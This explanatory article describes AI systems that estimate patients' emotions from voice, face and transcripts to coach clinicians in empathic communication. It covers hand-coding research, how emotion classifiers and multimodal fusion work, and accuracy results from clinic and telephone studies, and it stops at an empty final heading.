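# AI that reads patients' emotions and coaches clinicians in empathic communication

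## Why might a clinician need help noticing what a patient feels?

Some AI systems analyse the voices, faces or words in a conversation between a patient and a clinician, estimate what the patient feels or needs, and advise the clinician on how to respond. The advice may appear on a screen during the visit or in a report afterwards. Unlike chatbots that treat patients themselves, these systems leave the talking to the clinician. They grew out of several decades of research in which trained people scored recorded visits by hand. Much of the evidence that clinicians overlook patients' feelings comes from that research.

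Natasha Chida (2026), who directs a residency programme at the Johns Hopkins Hospital, describes a visit she took part in as a medical student in Miami in *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, an essay for Time. She had seen a patient with abdominal pain and constipation and settled on irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervising physician asked the patient the same questions, then paused and looked at the patient's face, which was turned to the ground. He said that she seemed worried and asked what she was thinking. After a silence, the patient told him that her sister had just been diagnosed with stage 4 colon cancer and that she feared she had it too. They talked for the next 15 minutes about the sister, the fear and future screening, though irritable bowel syndrome remained the most likely explanation.

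The supervisor first noticed the patient's lowered eyes. He did not yet know what they meant, since people also look down from shame, pain or tiredness, and he learned about the sister only because he asked. Then he responded by spending a quarter of an hour on the patient's fear. A clinician can fail at any of these steps. Chida writes that she had not noticed how frightened the patient was. Another doctor might see the lowered eyes but move on to the next question, leaving the patient alone with the fear.

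Some medical writers use "empathy" to mean the ability to understand what a patient needs, some to mean sensitivity to what the patient feels, and some to mean the ability to show either one. Bylund and Makoul (2002) used the last sense in *Empathic communication and gender in the physician–patient encounter*, because an observer can see only behaviour. In that sense, empathic communication means showing a patient, in words or behaviour, that one has noticed and understood their feelings and takes them seriously, which a physician may not do even when they feel a great deal.

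An empathic opportunity is a moment when a patient states or hints at an emotion and the clinician could respond to it. Hints are more common. *A model of empathic communication in the medical interview* (1997) drew on 23 transcripts and videotapes of visits to 21 primary care physicians. It found that patients seldom stated an emotion unprompted. They hinted at it, and some spoke openly once the physician invited them to. In most of the interviews, the physicians did not respond to either the hints or the open statements and returned to the previous topic, usually the symptoms. Some patients then tried again, with increasing intensity.

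### How often clinicians respond

In the best-known count, Kathryn Pollak, a social psychologist at Duke University, and her colleagues recorded nearly 400 conversations between 51 oncologists and their patients with advanced cancer, at clinics in Durham and Pittsburgh. Duke Health's *Cancer Patients' Emotional Concerns Frequently Go Unrecognized By Their Doctors* gives examples of the opportunities for empathy that the team counted. "I have been really depressed lately" was a direct opportunity, and "Does this mean I'm going to die?" an indirect one. The oncologists responded empathically 22% of the time, which meant legitimising the emotion, praising the patient's strength, offering support or asking the patient to say more.

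Lung cancer specialists at a Veterans Affairs hospital in the southern United States scored even lower, responding empathically to 39 of 384 opportunities (10%) across 20 recorded consultations. Half of those responses came in the last third of the consultation, although patients raised concerns evenly throughout. Outside cancer care, *A study of patient clues and physician responses* (2000) covered 116 routine visits taped in Oregon and Colorado in 1994. Surgeons responded positively to patients' emotions in 38% of cases and primary care physicians in 21%.

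Other researchers have reported better results. Bylund and Makoul videotaped general internists in Chicago and Vermont and scored their replies to 249 empathic opportunities on a six-level scale, the Empathic Communication Coding System. Physicians ignored or contradicted what the patient had said, the bottom level of the scale, in only 4% of the replies. In *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026) later adapted the scale to patients' written messages to family practices in Pennsylvania, dropping level 1, which depends on body language.

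| Level | What the clinician does | Office visits (249 opportunities) | Portal messages (483 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shares the feeling or a similar experience | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | Confirms that the feeling, progress or difficulty is legitimate | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| 3 | Acknowledges the central point, for example with a question or advice | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| 2 | Picks up a side issue | 4.4% | 10.8% |
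| 1 | Says "uh-huh" while doing something else | 3.2% | not used |
| 0 | Ignores or contradicts the patient | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| – | Had no chance to reply (visits), or only forwarded the message (portal) | 6.4% | 7.0% |

The two columns are very similar, but empathy can look rare or common in either one depending on which levels count as empathic. Shetty and colleagues counted only the top two levels and reported that 13.2% of replies expressed empathy. With the same cut-off, the internists would score just under 16%. If acknowledgement also counts, both groups pass 80%. The figures also depend on how an opportunity is defined. Bylund and Makoul accepted only clear, direct statements of emotion, progress or challenge and found about 2.5 per visit, even though they had picked visits with at least one. The lung cancer count comes to about 19 per consultation because it included concerns such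 as confusion about the cancer and mistrust of medical care.

So there is no single rate of missed opportunities. But most of these studies find that clinicians usually address the practical content of what a patient says, and much less often say anything about the feeling in it. The omission can be small. In *The Use of Expectancy and Empathy When Communicating With Patients*, a study of advanced breast cancer consultations, a patient called her liver biopsy hell, and the oncologist answered "No, well, right." The study found that such lapses were infrequent.

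Small differences in a clinician's reply can affect whether a patient keeps talking about an experience. In the 16 oncology consultations studied in *Oncologist responses to advanced cancer patients’ lived illness experiences and effects*, patients went on talking about life with the disease when the doctor hummed in response or tried to put the experience into words. Optimistic talk and medical evidence ended that discussion.

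None of this proves that the clinicians failed to notice distress, because a recording captures only the reply, and a doctor may have seen the distress but judged that the scan results had to come first. The Duke team and the researchers in Oregon and Colorado also used only audio, so they could not count a hand on the arm as a response or a patient's silent look at the floor as an opportunity. Asking both clinicians and patients gives better evidence that clinicians misjudge the situation. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* cites a large hospital study in which 78% of clinicians, but only 54% of patients, believed that medical encounters held enough empathy, and clinicians who think they are already doing well have little reason to look harder for what patients feel.

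The recordings only partly support the idea that clinicians miss opportunities for empathy because they lack time. Bylund and Makoul (2005), in *Examining empathy in medical encounters*, found that an opportunity and its response took 25.8 seconds on average, and somewhat longer when the response was more empathic. In the Oregon and Colorado study, visits with missed opportunities tended to run longer than visits with a positive response. That doesn't show that empathy saves time, since a longer visit can also contain more opportunities to miss.

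### How researchers score a visit by hand

Bylund and Makoul's procedure shows how much labour is involved. Bylund and an assistant separately watched ten visits, marked the opportunities, compared notes and tightened the rules, reaching 80% agreement on average. Bylund then went through 168 tapes to find 100 visits with at least one opportunity, and the team transcribed each opening statement and copied the segments to a master tape. Two trained assistants independently scored every response. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The assistants then discussed their disagreements, and Bylund settled the three that remained.

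The Roter Interaction Analysis System, or RIAS, covers the whole conversation, not only its emotional moments. Debra Roter's system dates from 1977, and EACH, an international association for healthcare communication, lists uses from emergency medicine to veterinary practice. Coders divide the talk into complete thoughts, which may be as short as one word, and give each thought one of about 40 codes, such as a medical question, reassurance or social chat. They work from the recording, without a transcript, according to *Exploring patient-centered aspects of home care communication*. In *Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations* (Lowe, Beach and colleagues, 2025), a single coder with more than ten years' experience scored the visits, which lasted about 18 minutes and required some 360 coding decisions each, one per statement.

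Codes for statements miss the tone of a conversation, so RIAS adds global affect ratings. The coder scores each speaker from 1 to 6 on qualities such as warmth, attentiveness, dominance, irritation and nervousness, and also rates the clinician for hurry and the patient for sadness and distress. Researchers call such observable patterns social signals. A coder can rate a voice as warm without claiming to know what the speaker feels. In *An Evaluation of Patient-Physician Communication Style During Telemedicine Consultations*, two coders working independently agreed on 87% to 100% of these ratings. Raw percentages overstate reliability when most scores are the same, as when both coders almost always mark sadness as absent, so these figures may not be better than a kappa of 0.73.

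A single score for a whole visit also doesn't show when the mood changed, so some researchers rate "thin slices" of about three minutes. *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 91 primary care visits that coders had rated this way. The visits were divided into 512 slices with 21 ratings each, more than 10,000 ratings in total.

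Manual coding on this scale is rarely practical outside grant-funded research. In *Automated empathy detection for oncology encounters*, Chen, Gibson and colleagues (2020) called the cost of manual annotation prohibitive and built software to detect both patients' opportunities for empathy and doctors' empathy from the words and sound of real consultations. The team included Pollak and James Tulsky, the senior investigator of the Duke study. Shetty and colleagues hand-coded 1,100 of 2.2 million patient messages, about one in 2,000, and cited the uncoded messages as a reason to try automation.

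Few studies measure how long it takes to analyse conversations by hand, but *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) gives a figure for research interviews about health services. A researcher needed 20 hours to apply four codes to three transcripts. At that pace, the full project, with 19 codes and 12 sites, would have taken nearly two years of full-time work. A hospital that wanted to give each of its doctors regular comments on ordinary visits would face a similar, ongoing workload.

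Early automated coding systems reduced the hours spent on hand-coding but still needed people to label examples for each new task. *Scalable LLM-based Coding of Dialogue in Healthcare Simulation* (2026) lists this among the reasons why systems built on BERT, an older language model, transfer poorly from one clinical setting to another. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can generate and assess language, can apply a coding scheme from written instructions. Developers still use hand-coding because they need reference labels (human judgements or patients' own reports) to score a system's estimates against.

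Recall is the share of true cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of the cases it flags that are true. If a visit holds ten empathic opportunities and a system raises eight flags, six of them correct, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Precision is hard to keep high when the target is rare. Broadbridge and Venetis (2024), in *Examining the role of pre‐visit anxiety on patient uncertainty*, found about one openly emotional statement every nine minutes in 51 breast cancer consultations, so a system that listens throughout has many chances to raise false alarms.

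### What a system can take on

A system may take on any of four tasks, and few of the claims made for this technology apply to all of them.

AI can record cues with a camera, which registers gaze and expression, or a microphone, which picks up pitch, pauses and interruptions. The easiest source is the ambient scribe, software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note, because it already produces a transcript. Bedmutha and colleagues cite one vendor, Nabla, which claims to have transcribed around 7 million visits. A transcript would have been little use to the student in Miami, though, because the patient's fear showed in her eyes but not in her words until the supervisor asked his question. Chida argues that AI reasons with the input it receives and "cannot decide what deserves attention before data exist." She has a point about this first task, since people limit which signs of feeling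 the AI can use when they choose between a camera and a transcript.

The AI can estimate an emotion or a need from those cues. It might name an emotion such as fear, identify a social signal such as the clinician's dominance, or mark where an opportunity for empathy arose in the transcript. The supervisor made the same step, from noticing a cue to understanding it, by asking.

AI can prompt the clinician during the visit, while there is still time to ask what the patient feels. Such a prompt could have helped Chida's patient that same day, but a wrong or badly timed one distracts the clinician from the patient.

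The software can also give feedback after the visit, when the clinician has time to review what the patient said and their own replies. This idea is older than the current software. By 2007, Pollak's team was studying personalised CD-ROMs that played oncologists moments from their own recorded visits, including some where they had responded with empathy and some where they could have done better.

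## How does a system turn voice, face and words into an estimate of emotion?

Software that advises a clinician must first turn a recording into an estimate of what the patient feels. An invented minute from a clinic visit can illustrate the steps. A doctor tells a 58-year-old man that his chest scan shows a small nodule in the right lung. The doctor explains that most such nodules are harmless and that a second scan in three months will show whether this one has grown. The patient doesn't answer for four seconds. He looks at his hands, presses his lips together and then says in a low, quiet voice, "Okay. Three months. Um, no, that's fine." The doctor starts talking about the booking desk before the patient has finished the last word.

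A person in the room might well guess that he was worried. A computer has to work from a long series of numbers.

### From a recording to separate turns

The position of the microphone varies between systems. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) used one clipped to the doctor's clothing at a clinic in Shenzhen, and *CommSense* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) used a smartwatch. Yeung and colleagues stored the sound at 16,000 values per second, so the invented minute becomes 960,000 numbers. They also filtered out background noise and raised the volume by 10 decibels. Loudness is one of the cues to emotion, but a microphone on the doctor picks up the patient from further away, so changes in his loudness are more informative than its absolute level.

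Software then works out who spoke when, a step called diarisation. Mistakes here affect everything that follows. If the program attributes the doctor's brisk "Good, the desk will book it" to the patient, the patient will seem far more cheerful than he was.

Once the program has separated the speakers, it can measure how they take turns. *ConverSense* (Bedmutha, Tsedenbal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that rates primary care visits from sound alone. It counts any gap between two turns as a pause and any overlap as an interruption. In the invented minute, it would count one long pause and one interruption. The researchers concede that the interruption rule is crude. A doctor who says "mm-hm" while the patient speaks would also count as interrupting.

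Speech recognition software turns the same recording into text, often with the time at which each phrase began. The program also cuts the recording into pieces, whose length depends on what it will measure:

- Voice measurements use very short frames. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy Using the Vocals of Mental Health Helpline Counselors* used frames of 30 milliseconds, of which a minute holds 2,000.
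- Yeung and colleagues assigned one emotion to each segment of 5 to 50 seconds. They kept the clinician's reply in the segment for context, so a label meant for the patient may rest partly on the doctor's voice.
- ConverSense rates slices of three minutes, so the invented minute would fill a third of one.

### Voice

The older way to analyse a voice is to measure properties that researchers chose in advance. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, roughly 120 times a second in a typical man. Energy stands in for loudness. A program takes the N values in a frame, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root:

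E = √[(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / N]

At 16,000 values per second, a 30-millisecond frame contains N = 480 values. Suppose the energy in the patient's voice averaged 0.10 while he described his cough earlier in the visit and 0.05 when he said "that's fine". The energy fell by half, or about 6 decibels.

Spectral features describe how a voice's energy spreads across low and high frequencies. The spectral centroid is the average frequency, weighted by energy, and is lower in a muffled voice than in a sharp one. The rolloff is the frequency below which 85% of the energy lies. The mel-frequency cepstral coefficients summarise the overall shape of the spectrum, which changes with the shape of the speaker's throat and mouth.

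None of these measurements has a fixed emotional meaning, since a low, quiet voice may come from fear, a sore throat or habit. A classifier therefore learns from examples that people have labelled. ConverSense first joins up everything the patient said in a slice, because single short turns give unstable measurements, and does the same for the clinician. It calculates 152 features of the voices and 26 of turn-taking, pauses and interruptions. Bedmutha and colleagues then tried several fairly simple classifiers, including logistic regression, partly because clinicians are more likely to trust a result if someone can explain what produced it. Logistic regression multiplies each of the 178 features by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts z into a number between 0 and 1:

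p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If z is 0.85, the classifier's confidence, p, is 0.70. That confidence is well calibrated if about seven in ten of the cases that score 0.70 turn out to be true.

The same feature can raise one rating and lower another. In the research behind ConverSense, quick replies were associated with engagement and slow ones with warmth. The team rated only dominance, interactivity, engagement and warmth, because earlier work had linked each of them to both sound and clinical care. They left out empathy because they found no research linking it to vocal behaviour in clinical visits. There is some evidence from outside the clinic, where the helpline study found 14 vocal features that distinguished more empathic from less empathic speech, though only in female counsellors and across 57 calls. That study rated the counsellors' empathy, not the callers' feelings.

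Newer systems learn their own features. Emotion2vec+, an open-source model that Yeung and colleagues tested, takes in the raw sound wave. Its first stage of training uses no emotion labels. One copy of the network learns to reproduce the output of another, both for individual frames and for whole utterances, and so learns to condense speech into a short list of numbers. A simple final layer then learns to sort those lists into emotions, which takes far fewer labelled examples.

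SenseVoice, another open-source model, takes as input a table computed from the raw wave, which lists the energy in 80 frequency bands for each short moment of sound. The bands are spaced roughly as in human hearing. A single network uses this table to produce the transcript, the language, sound events such as laughter, and an emotion. With either model, the developer no longer has to decide whether a falling pitch matters, but has a harder time explaining to a doctor why the label was "sad".

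### Face

Software for faces has developed along similar lines. The best-known catalogue of facial movements is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides expressions into "action units", each produced by one muscle or a small group. Lowering the brows is unit 4, pulling up the corners of the mouth is unit 12, and pressing the lips together is unit 24. Human coders go through a video and note which units appear and how strongly.

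A program that automates this finds the face in each video frame, locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and estimates which units are active. At 30 frames per second, the invented minute has 1,800 frames. The program would find unit 24 in perhaps 60 of them, along with a lowered head and a gaze away from the doctor. These results describe only movement, so a second classifier has to infer worry from pressed lips, and psychologists dispute how reliable that inference is.

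Learned video models take in the pixels of a clip and learn from labelled examples which patterns go with which emotion. Because they don't rely on a list of facial muscles, they can also use posture and timing. But they can pick up irrelevant patterns too, such as the lighting in the rooms where most of the sad clips were filmed, and a developer may not notice.

Two earlier tools, EQClinic and ReflectLive, used cameras on video calls with patients. Bedmutha and colleagues report that in EQClinic, a system for medical students, the intensity of smiles and frowns and the amount of nodding were among the most useful features. ReflectLive tracked clinicians' gaze and body movement as well as sound. On a video call both people usually face a camera, but in an examination room the patient may be lying down or wearing a mask. The ConverSense team chose sound alone partly because microphones are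 easier to place and less intrusive than cameras.

### Words

An LLM can rate a transcript without being trained for the task. In *SocialLM*, a later version of their study of language models and social behaviour in clinics, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three LLMs of very different sizes the transcript of one three-minute slice at a time. Each prompt specified the model's role, the behaviour to judge and the form of the answer. For the man with the lung nodule, a prompt in this style might ask the model to act as an expert rater of medical visits, read the slice and judge, yes or no, whether the patient shows emotional distress. Separate prompts would cover the doctor's warmth and the rest of the 20 behaviours.

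Some of the team's prompts included a few slices that people had already rated, and some included an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The team could not give the models an official definition of each behaviour because the human raters had never had a written guide. New raters had learned from experienced ones until their scores agreed.

Words can reveal things that pitch can't. If the patient had added "My brother had one of these", the transcript would explain his silence. An LLM can also draw on general knowledge. It may rate the man as distressed even though he said he was fine, because most people find news of a lung nodule frightening. That guess may well be right, but it is based on patients in general, so a calm patient who gave the same answer would get the same rating.

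### Named emotions, scales and social signals

Systems also differ in the kind of output they produce. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last row is based on the assumption that the minute is typical of its slice.

| Kind of output | Possible result for the invented minute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named emotion | Patient: neutral 0.55, fear 0.25, sadness 0.20 | The list may lack the right word |
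| Scales of pleasantness and arousal | Patient: pleasantness −0.4, arousal +0.1 (each from −1 to +1) | Different emotions can get the same scores |
| Social signals | Doctor: dominance high, warmth neutral. Patient: engagement neutral | They may not name what the patient feels |

Yeung and colleagues classified emotion as happy, sad, fear, anger, neutral or surprised because open-source models produce those six labels. They acknowledged that worry, distress and the flat voice of someone in pain don't fit these labels well. Those are the feelings a doctor in a spine clinic would most want to know about.

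Rating emotion on scales avoids having to choose a word for it. Pleasantness, which psychologists call valence, runs from miserable to delighted, and arousal runs from sleepy to agitated. A system can rate the man's mood as mildly unpleasant without naming it, and a chart can show it worsening over the visit. But fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they get similar ratings even though a doctor would respond to them very differently.

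*SocialLM* uses the 12 affect ratings from RIAS, the hand-coding system, to describe social signals from both the clinician and the patient. Nine of the ratings apply to both people: dominance, attentiveness, warmth, engagement, empathy, respect, interactivity, irritation and nervousness. With the clinician's hurry and the patient's sadness and distress, that makes 21 ratings per slice. The study used 20, because no clinician in the recordings seemed nervous.

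The software's output is coarser than the raters' six-point scale because extreme scores are rare. In *SocialLM*, Bedmutha and colleagues reduced every rating to yes or no, counting warmth as high from 4 upwards and sadness as present above 1. ConverSense's developers dropped the low scores because there were too few for its models to learn from. The models can therefore rate a doctor's warmth only as neutral or high, which the dashboard plots as 3 or 5, so a cold doctor would look the same as an ordinary one.

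A three-minute "thin slice" is short enough to show changes within a visit but long compared with a single emotional moment. Bedmutha and colleagues cut 103 visits, averaging 34 minutes, into 531 usable slices, so a clinician could see that warmth had faded towards the end. The four seconds in which the patient looked at his hands make up about 2% of a slice. If he talked easily about his job for two minutes of the same slice, the system might rate his engagement as normal. Slices are better suited to reviewing a doctor's general manner than to finding the sentence that needed a different reply.

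### When the voice and the words disagree

A system with several channels has to combine them. It can pool all the features and train one classifier on them. Like the oncology software that Chen and colleagues built, CommSense uses both words and sound. It judges whether each segment of a conversation is good or bad on five measures, such as empathy and clarity. Another way is to make a separate estimate from each channel and take a weighted average:

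P = (w_voice × p_voice) + (w_words × p_words)

Each p is one channel's estimate of the probability that the patient is distressed, each w is the weight of that channel, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the patient's voice gives 0.70, the value from the earlier calculation, and his words give only 0.10, since he said that he was fine. If the developer gives the words a weight of 0.6 and the voice 0.4:

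P = (0.4 × 0.70) + (0.6 × 0.10) = 0.34

With a threshold of 0.50, the system does not flag the moment. If the voice has a weight of 0.8 and the words 0.2, P is 0.58 and the system flags it. Adding a camera could also change the result. If the estimate from the face is 0.90, and the weights are 0.3 for the voice, 0.3 for the face and 0.4 for the words, P is 0.52, just above the threshold. The patient's behaviour is the same in each case. Developers usually set the weights by finding the values that best match human labels, so they depend on whose visits were labelled and on what the labellers could see and hear.

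The average also hides disagreement between the channels. The patient's calm words and unhappy voice would produce the same result as two channels that both gave 0.34, yet the mismatch might prompt a good doctor to ask another question. A system that reported "words reassuring, voice subdued" would give the doctor more information than a single score, and would leave the interpretation to someone who knows the patient.

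Some systems have no confidence values to combine. The health system where the *SocialLM* team worked did not allow access to the models' underlying probabilities, so each LLM gave only a yes or a no. The team weighted the answers from nine combinations of model and prompt by how well each combination had matched human raters on slices from the same part of the visit (start, middle or end) and the same broad racial group (white or non-white), so the method requires the patient's race. Another small classifier turned the weighted answers into a final yes or no. All nine combinations used the same transcript, so combining their answers could correct an error of judgement but could not recover a pause missing from the transcript.

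### What a system loses with sound or text alone

A system that receives only sound misses facial cues such as lowered eyes and pressed lips. If it also ignores the words, as ConverSense does by design, it can't tell a quiet answer about a lung nodule from one about parking. ConverSense's developers left out the rating for interest because judging interest requires knowing what people are talking about.

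Text alone matters more in practice, because ambient scribes supply text. Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell at the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 articles on these tools in 2026. They describe a "written language bias", quoted in STV News' *AI scribes failing to capture 'vital information' when generating medical notes*, in which the software turns a spoken consultation into text and then treats the text as the consultation. According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), the review found that the tools miss gestures, facial expressions and silences. Speech recognition also often drops or garbles sounds such as "um" and "hmm", which can signal uncertainty. In the invented minute, the doctor's software might keep only "Okay. Three months. No, that's fine."

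Only 13 of the 27 articles in the review were empirical studies, and its account of the risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces, so it is weak evidence of how often the missing cues harm patients. There is much less doubt that cues go missing, because only a camera can record a facial expression. Developers could restore some of the other cues, for example by using a transcript's timestamps to mark a four-second silence.

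More evidence of emotion is lost when the scribe turns the transcript into a clinical note. Kuhn (2026) stresses in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that the draft note is the product of several conversions, not a direct record of the visit. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports that the summaries favour clinical facts over patients' accounts of their illness. A coaching tool working from the note would probably find "repeat CT in three months, patient agrees" and no sign of worry.

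Some clinicians already compensate for what the microphone misses. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, several described saying aloud what a patient was pointing at so that the software would record it. The same habit would work for feelings. A doctor who says "You've gone quiet" puts the silence into the transcript and gives the patient a chance to explain it.

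### Models that process live video

Newer AI models can process sound and video together during a live conversation. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI, that conducts video consultations itself rather than coaching clinicians. One of its components is meant to monitor how the patient looks and sounds.

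AMIE divides the work because a model that examines every cue carefully is too slow to hold a conversation. A "Talker" speaks to the patient and, to save time, processes only the last five seconds of video. A "Planner" keeps track of the diagnosis and what to ask next. A "Perception Agent" examines a longer stretch of sound and video and keeps a running list of relevant signs, such as a cough at the start of the call. With this setup, AMIE responded in 2.6 seconds on average. The Talker's five seconds of video would soon no longer include the man's pressed lips, but that sign would still be available if the Perception Agent had listed it.

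Google's team tested these abilities on short audio and video clips, with an LLM grading each response from 0 to 1. The Talker alone averaged 42%, and adding the Perception Agent raised that to 58%. AMIE scored 88% on signs of pain, which are often large movements such as wincing or guarding a limb. But it scored 29% on a category that covers the patient's emotional state, how expressive they are and whether their mood fits what they are saying. The man who said "that's fine" in a low, quiet voice belongs in that category.

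AMIE nevertheless seemed empathic. In 100 consultations with actors playing patients, physicians who reviewed the recordings scored its empathy at 82%, against 71% for primary care doctors, who had to keep their cameras off. The actors rated the two about equally. A high empathy score therefore doesn't show that a system has noticed how a patient feels. It can read moods poorly and still respond in kind and suitable language, probably because much of that language follows from what the patient says.

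Nagda and colleagues also cite research finding that current voice systems can reliably identify distress or sarcasm when asked, but often disregard it when making a decision. If the developer of a coaching tool gives such a model the recording and asks only what the doctor should say next, the advice may be based on the words "that's fine" alone. The prompt would have to ask about the man's voice as well.

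## How accurate are the estimates in real consultations?

Researchers have tested most emotion recognition software on actors, who record short sentences in a studio and make each emotion easy to hear. Patients in a clinic mostly describe symptoms in an ordinary voice, often over background noise and other people's talk. A high score on actors is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will do in a clinic. Researchers have only recently begun to test current models on real patients.

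### A spine clinic in Shenzhen

Yeung and colleagues took 65 speech clips, averaging 18 seconds, from consultations at their spine clinic, one from each of 31 patients and 34 relatives. The hospital had recorded the consultations for patient-education videos. Up to six trained researchers listened to each clip, and each chose one of the six labels. The majority's choice became the reference label, and a clinician reviewed the 14 clips on which the listeners had agreed less than chance would predict.

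The listeners labelled 38 of the 65 stretches of speech neutral (58.5%), nine sad, six happy, five fearful, four surprised and three angry. Three open-source systems then classified the same speech from sound alone. Two of them, SenseVoice and FunASR, produced identical labels for all 65, so the study in effect compared SenseVoice with emotion2vec+.

SenseVoice matched the reference label 40 times out of 65, or 61.5%. A program that ignored the recording and always answered "neutral" would have matched it 38 times. With a sample this small, SenseVoice's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 49% to 73%, so a lead of two answers doesn't show that it is better than always answering "neutral". Emotion2vec+ matched the label 36 times, fewer than the always-neutral program would have.

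Which emotions the models missed matters more than their overall accuracy. SenseVoice recognised 37 of the 38 neutral stretches and three of the six happy ones, but none of the 21 that the listeners had called sad, fearful, angry or surprised. Of those 21, emotion2vec+ recognised only one, a sad one. The three happy stretches that SenseVoice recognised were all spoken by relatives, so it correctly identified no emotion except neutral in patients.

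The same study also reports accuracies of 87.2% and 92.5% for SenseVoice. Both figures are correct, and a vendor could advertise either one.

The 87.2% is a "per-class accuracy". To calculate it, one turns each six-way choice into six yes-or-no questions: is this stretch happy, is it sad, and so on. Suppose the listeners chose fear and the software answered "neutral". The software is then wrong on two of the questions ("Is it fear?" and "Is it neutral?") but right on the other four, because it correctly denied that the speaker was happy, sad, angry or surprised. Each wrong label therefore costs only two marks out of six. SenseVoice made 25 errors on 65 stretches:

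1 − (2 × 25) / (6 × 65) = 0.872

The program that always answers "neutral" makes 27 errors and scores 86.2%.

The 92.5% comes from the same yes-or-no questions but gives more weight to the rarer emotions, so software can score well by never detecting fear or anger. Only three of the 65 stretches of speech were angry, so a program that always answers "no" to "Is it anger?" is right in 62 cases (95%), and that result counts for more than the result on neutral speech.

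Mean recall is a less misleading measure. It is the percentage of each emotion's instances that the software identified, averaged across the six emotions. SenseVoice identified 97.4% of neutral instances, 50% of happy ones and none of the other four emotions, so its mean recall is 24.6%.

| Measure | Emotion2vec+ | SenseVoice | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55.4% | 61.5% | 58.5% |
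| Per-class accuracy | 85.1% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Per-class accuracy, weighted towards rare emotions | 90.6% | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| Mean recall | 24.2% | 24.6% | 16.7% |

Yeung and colleagues point out that the higher figures are misleading. Readers can run the same check on any accuracy claim for this kind of software by comparing it with the score of a program that always gives the same answer. For a coaching tool, it also helps to know the recall on sadness and fear, since doctors don't need help noticing that a patient sounds normal.

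The listeners who supplied the reference labels often disagreed. Their median kappa was 0.230, far below the 0.73 that Bylund and Makoul's assistants reached when they scored doctors' replies. Agreement was good for happy speech, at 0.760 on average, but close to chance for fear (0.076) and surprise (0.013). Some of the speakers whose fear SenseVoice "missed" may therefore not have been afraid, and some whom the listeners called neutral may have been.

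Noisy labels probably don't explain the whole result, though. SenseVoice did only a little better on the stretches where the listeners agreed reasonably well (64.1% correct) than on the others (57.7%). If the software could recognise 30% of such emotions, the chance of it missing 21 in a row would be less than one in a thousand. The study is too small to show how often these systems would recognise that a patient is frightened in another clinic or language, but it gives no reason to expect them to do so often.

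### Frustrated patients on the telephone

Listeners agree much more when they have to judge one fairly distinct state. For *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), Michael, Ellis and colleagues asked three annotators whether patients sounded frustrated in 150 turns from six telephone calls. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.67 to 0.78. These were real patients receiving follow-up after eye care, but they were talking to an AI voice agent made by Ufonia, which employs most of the researchers. People may well sound different when annoyed with a machine. Still, this is the most detailed recent test of whether software needs to hear a patient's voice.

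Across more than 2,000 calls, about 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in a standard collection of acted speech. Transcripts of short answers contain almost no evidence of emotion. For example, two patients in different calls both answered "Some of the time", and the annotators heard frustration in one but not the other.

The researchers later added 24 calls, which only one annotator labelled, bringing the total to 714 turns, 140 of them frustrated. They gave five AI models each turn as a transcript or as audio and scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of frustrated turns that the model flagged and the share of other turns that it did not flag. Guessing scores 50%, as does giving the same answer every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored 66.6% from transcripts and 70.2% from audio. A program that used only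 the number of words the patient had spoken scored 57.3%.

The models did poorly on one-word answers, which these averages do not show. The 30 calls contained 39 frustrated turns of a single word, and each model found only three or four of them from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 when it was given the audio and told to attend to how the patient spoke, but it also flagged 77 one-word answers that were not frustrated. Its recall on one-word turns was 59% and its precision 23%. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary calls, because the researchers had looked for calls likely to contain frustration.

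The improvement also depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. When Michael and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same sound with a neutral instruction, it found four of the 39. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from the same family, found four even when told to listen to the delivery, and its overall accuracy was lower with sound than with text. The Qwen and Voxtral models, both small and open, also did worse with sound. A hospital could therefore lose much of the benefit of a tool that had passed its tests when the supplier updated the model or reworded a prompt.

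When the software misses a patient's frustration, it shows no warning, and the clinician may take that as reassurance. Among the turns that both Gemini 2.5 models judged calm on every run, annotators had heard frustration in 13.0% when the models used text and in 6.9% when they used sound and were instructed to listen.

The study also compared the models' scores on actors and real patients. The researchers built an acted set with about the same mix of short and long turns as the patient set and had the same three annotators check it. Three of the models scored about eight percentage points higher on the actors than on the patients. The scores hardly changed when the researchers degraded the studio recordings to telephone quality, so sound quality did not explain the gap.

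Giving the models up to six of the patient's earlier turns did not solve the problem either. Accuracy from text rose by about two points and then levelled off. The annotators, who could also listen to the surrounding conversation, agreed with each other almost as much on one-word answers as on long ones. People could judge even a bare "No" from something in the recordings that the models mostly failed to use.

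### Social signals in primary care

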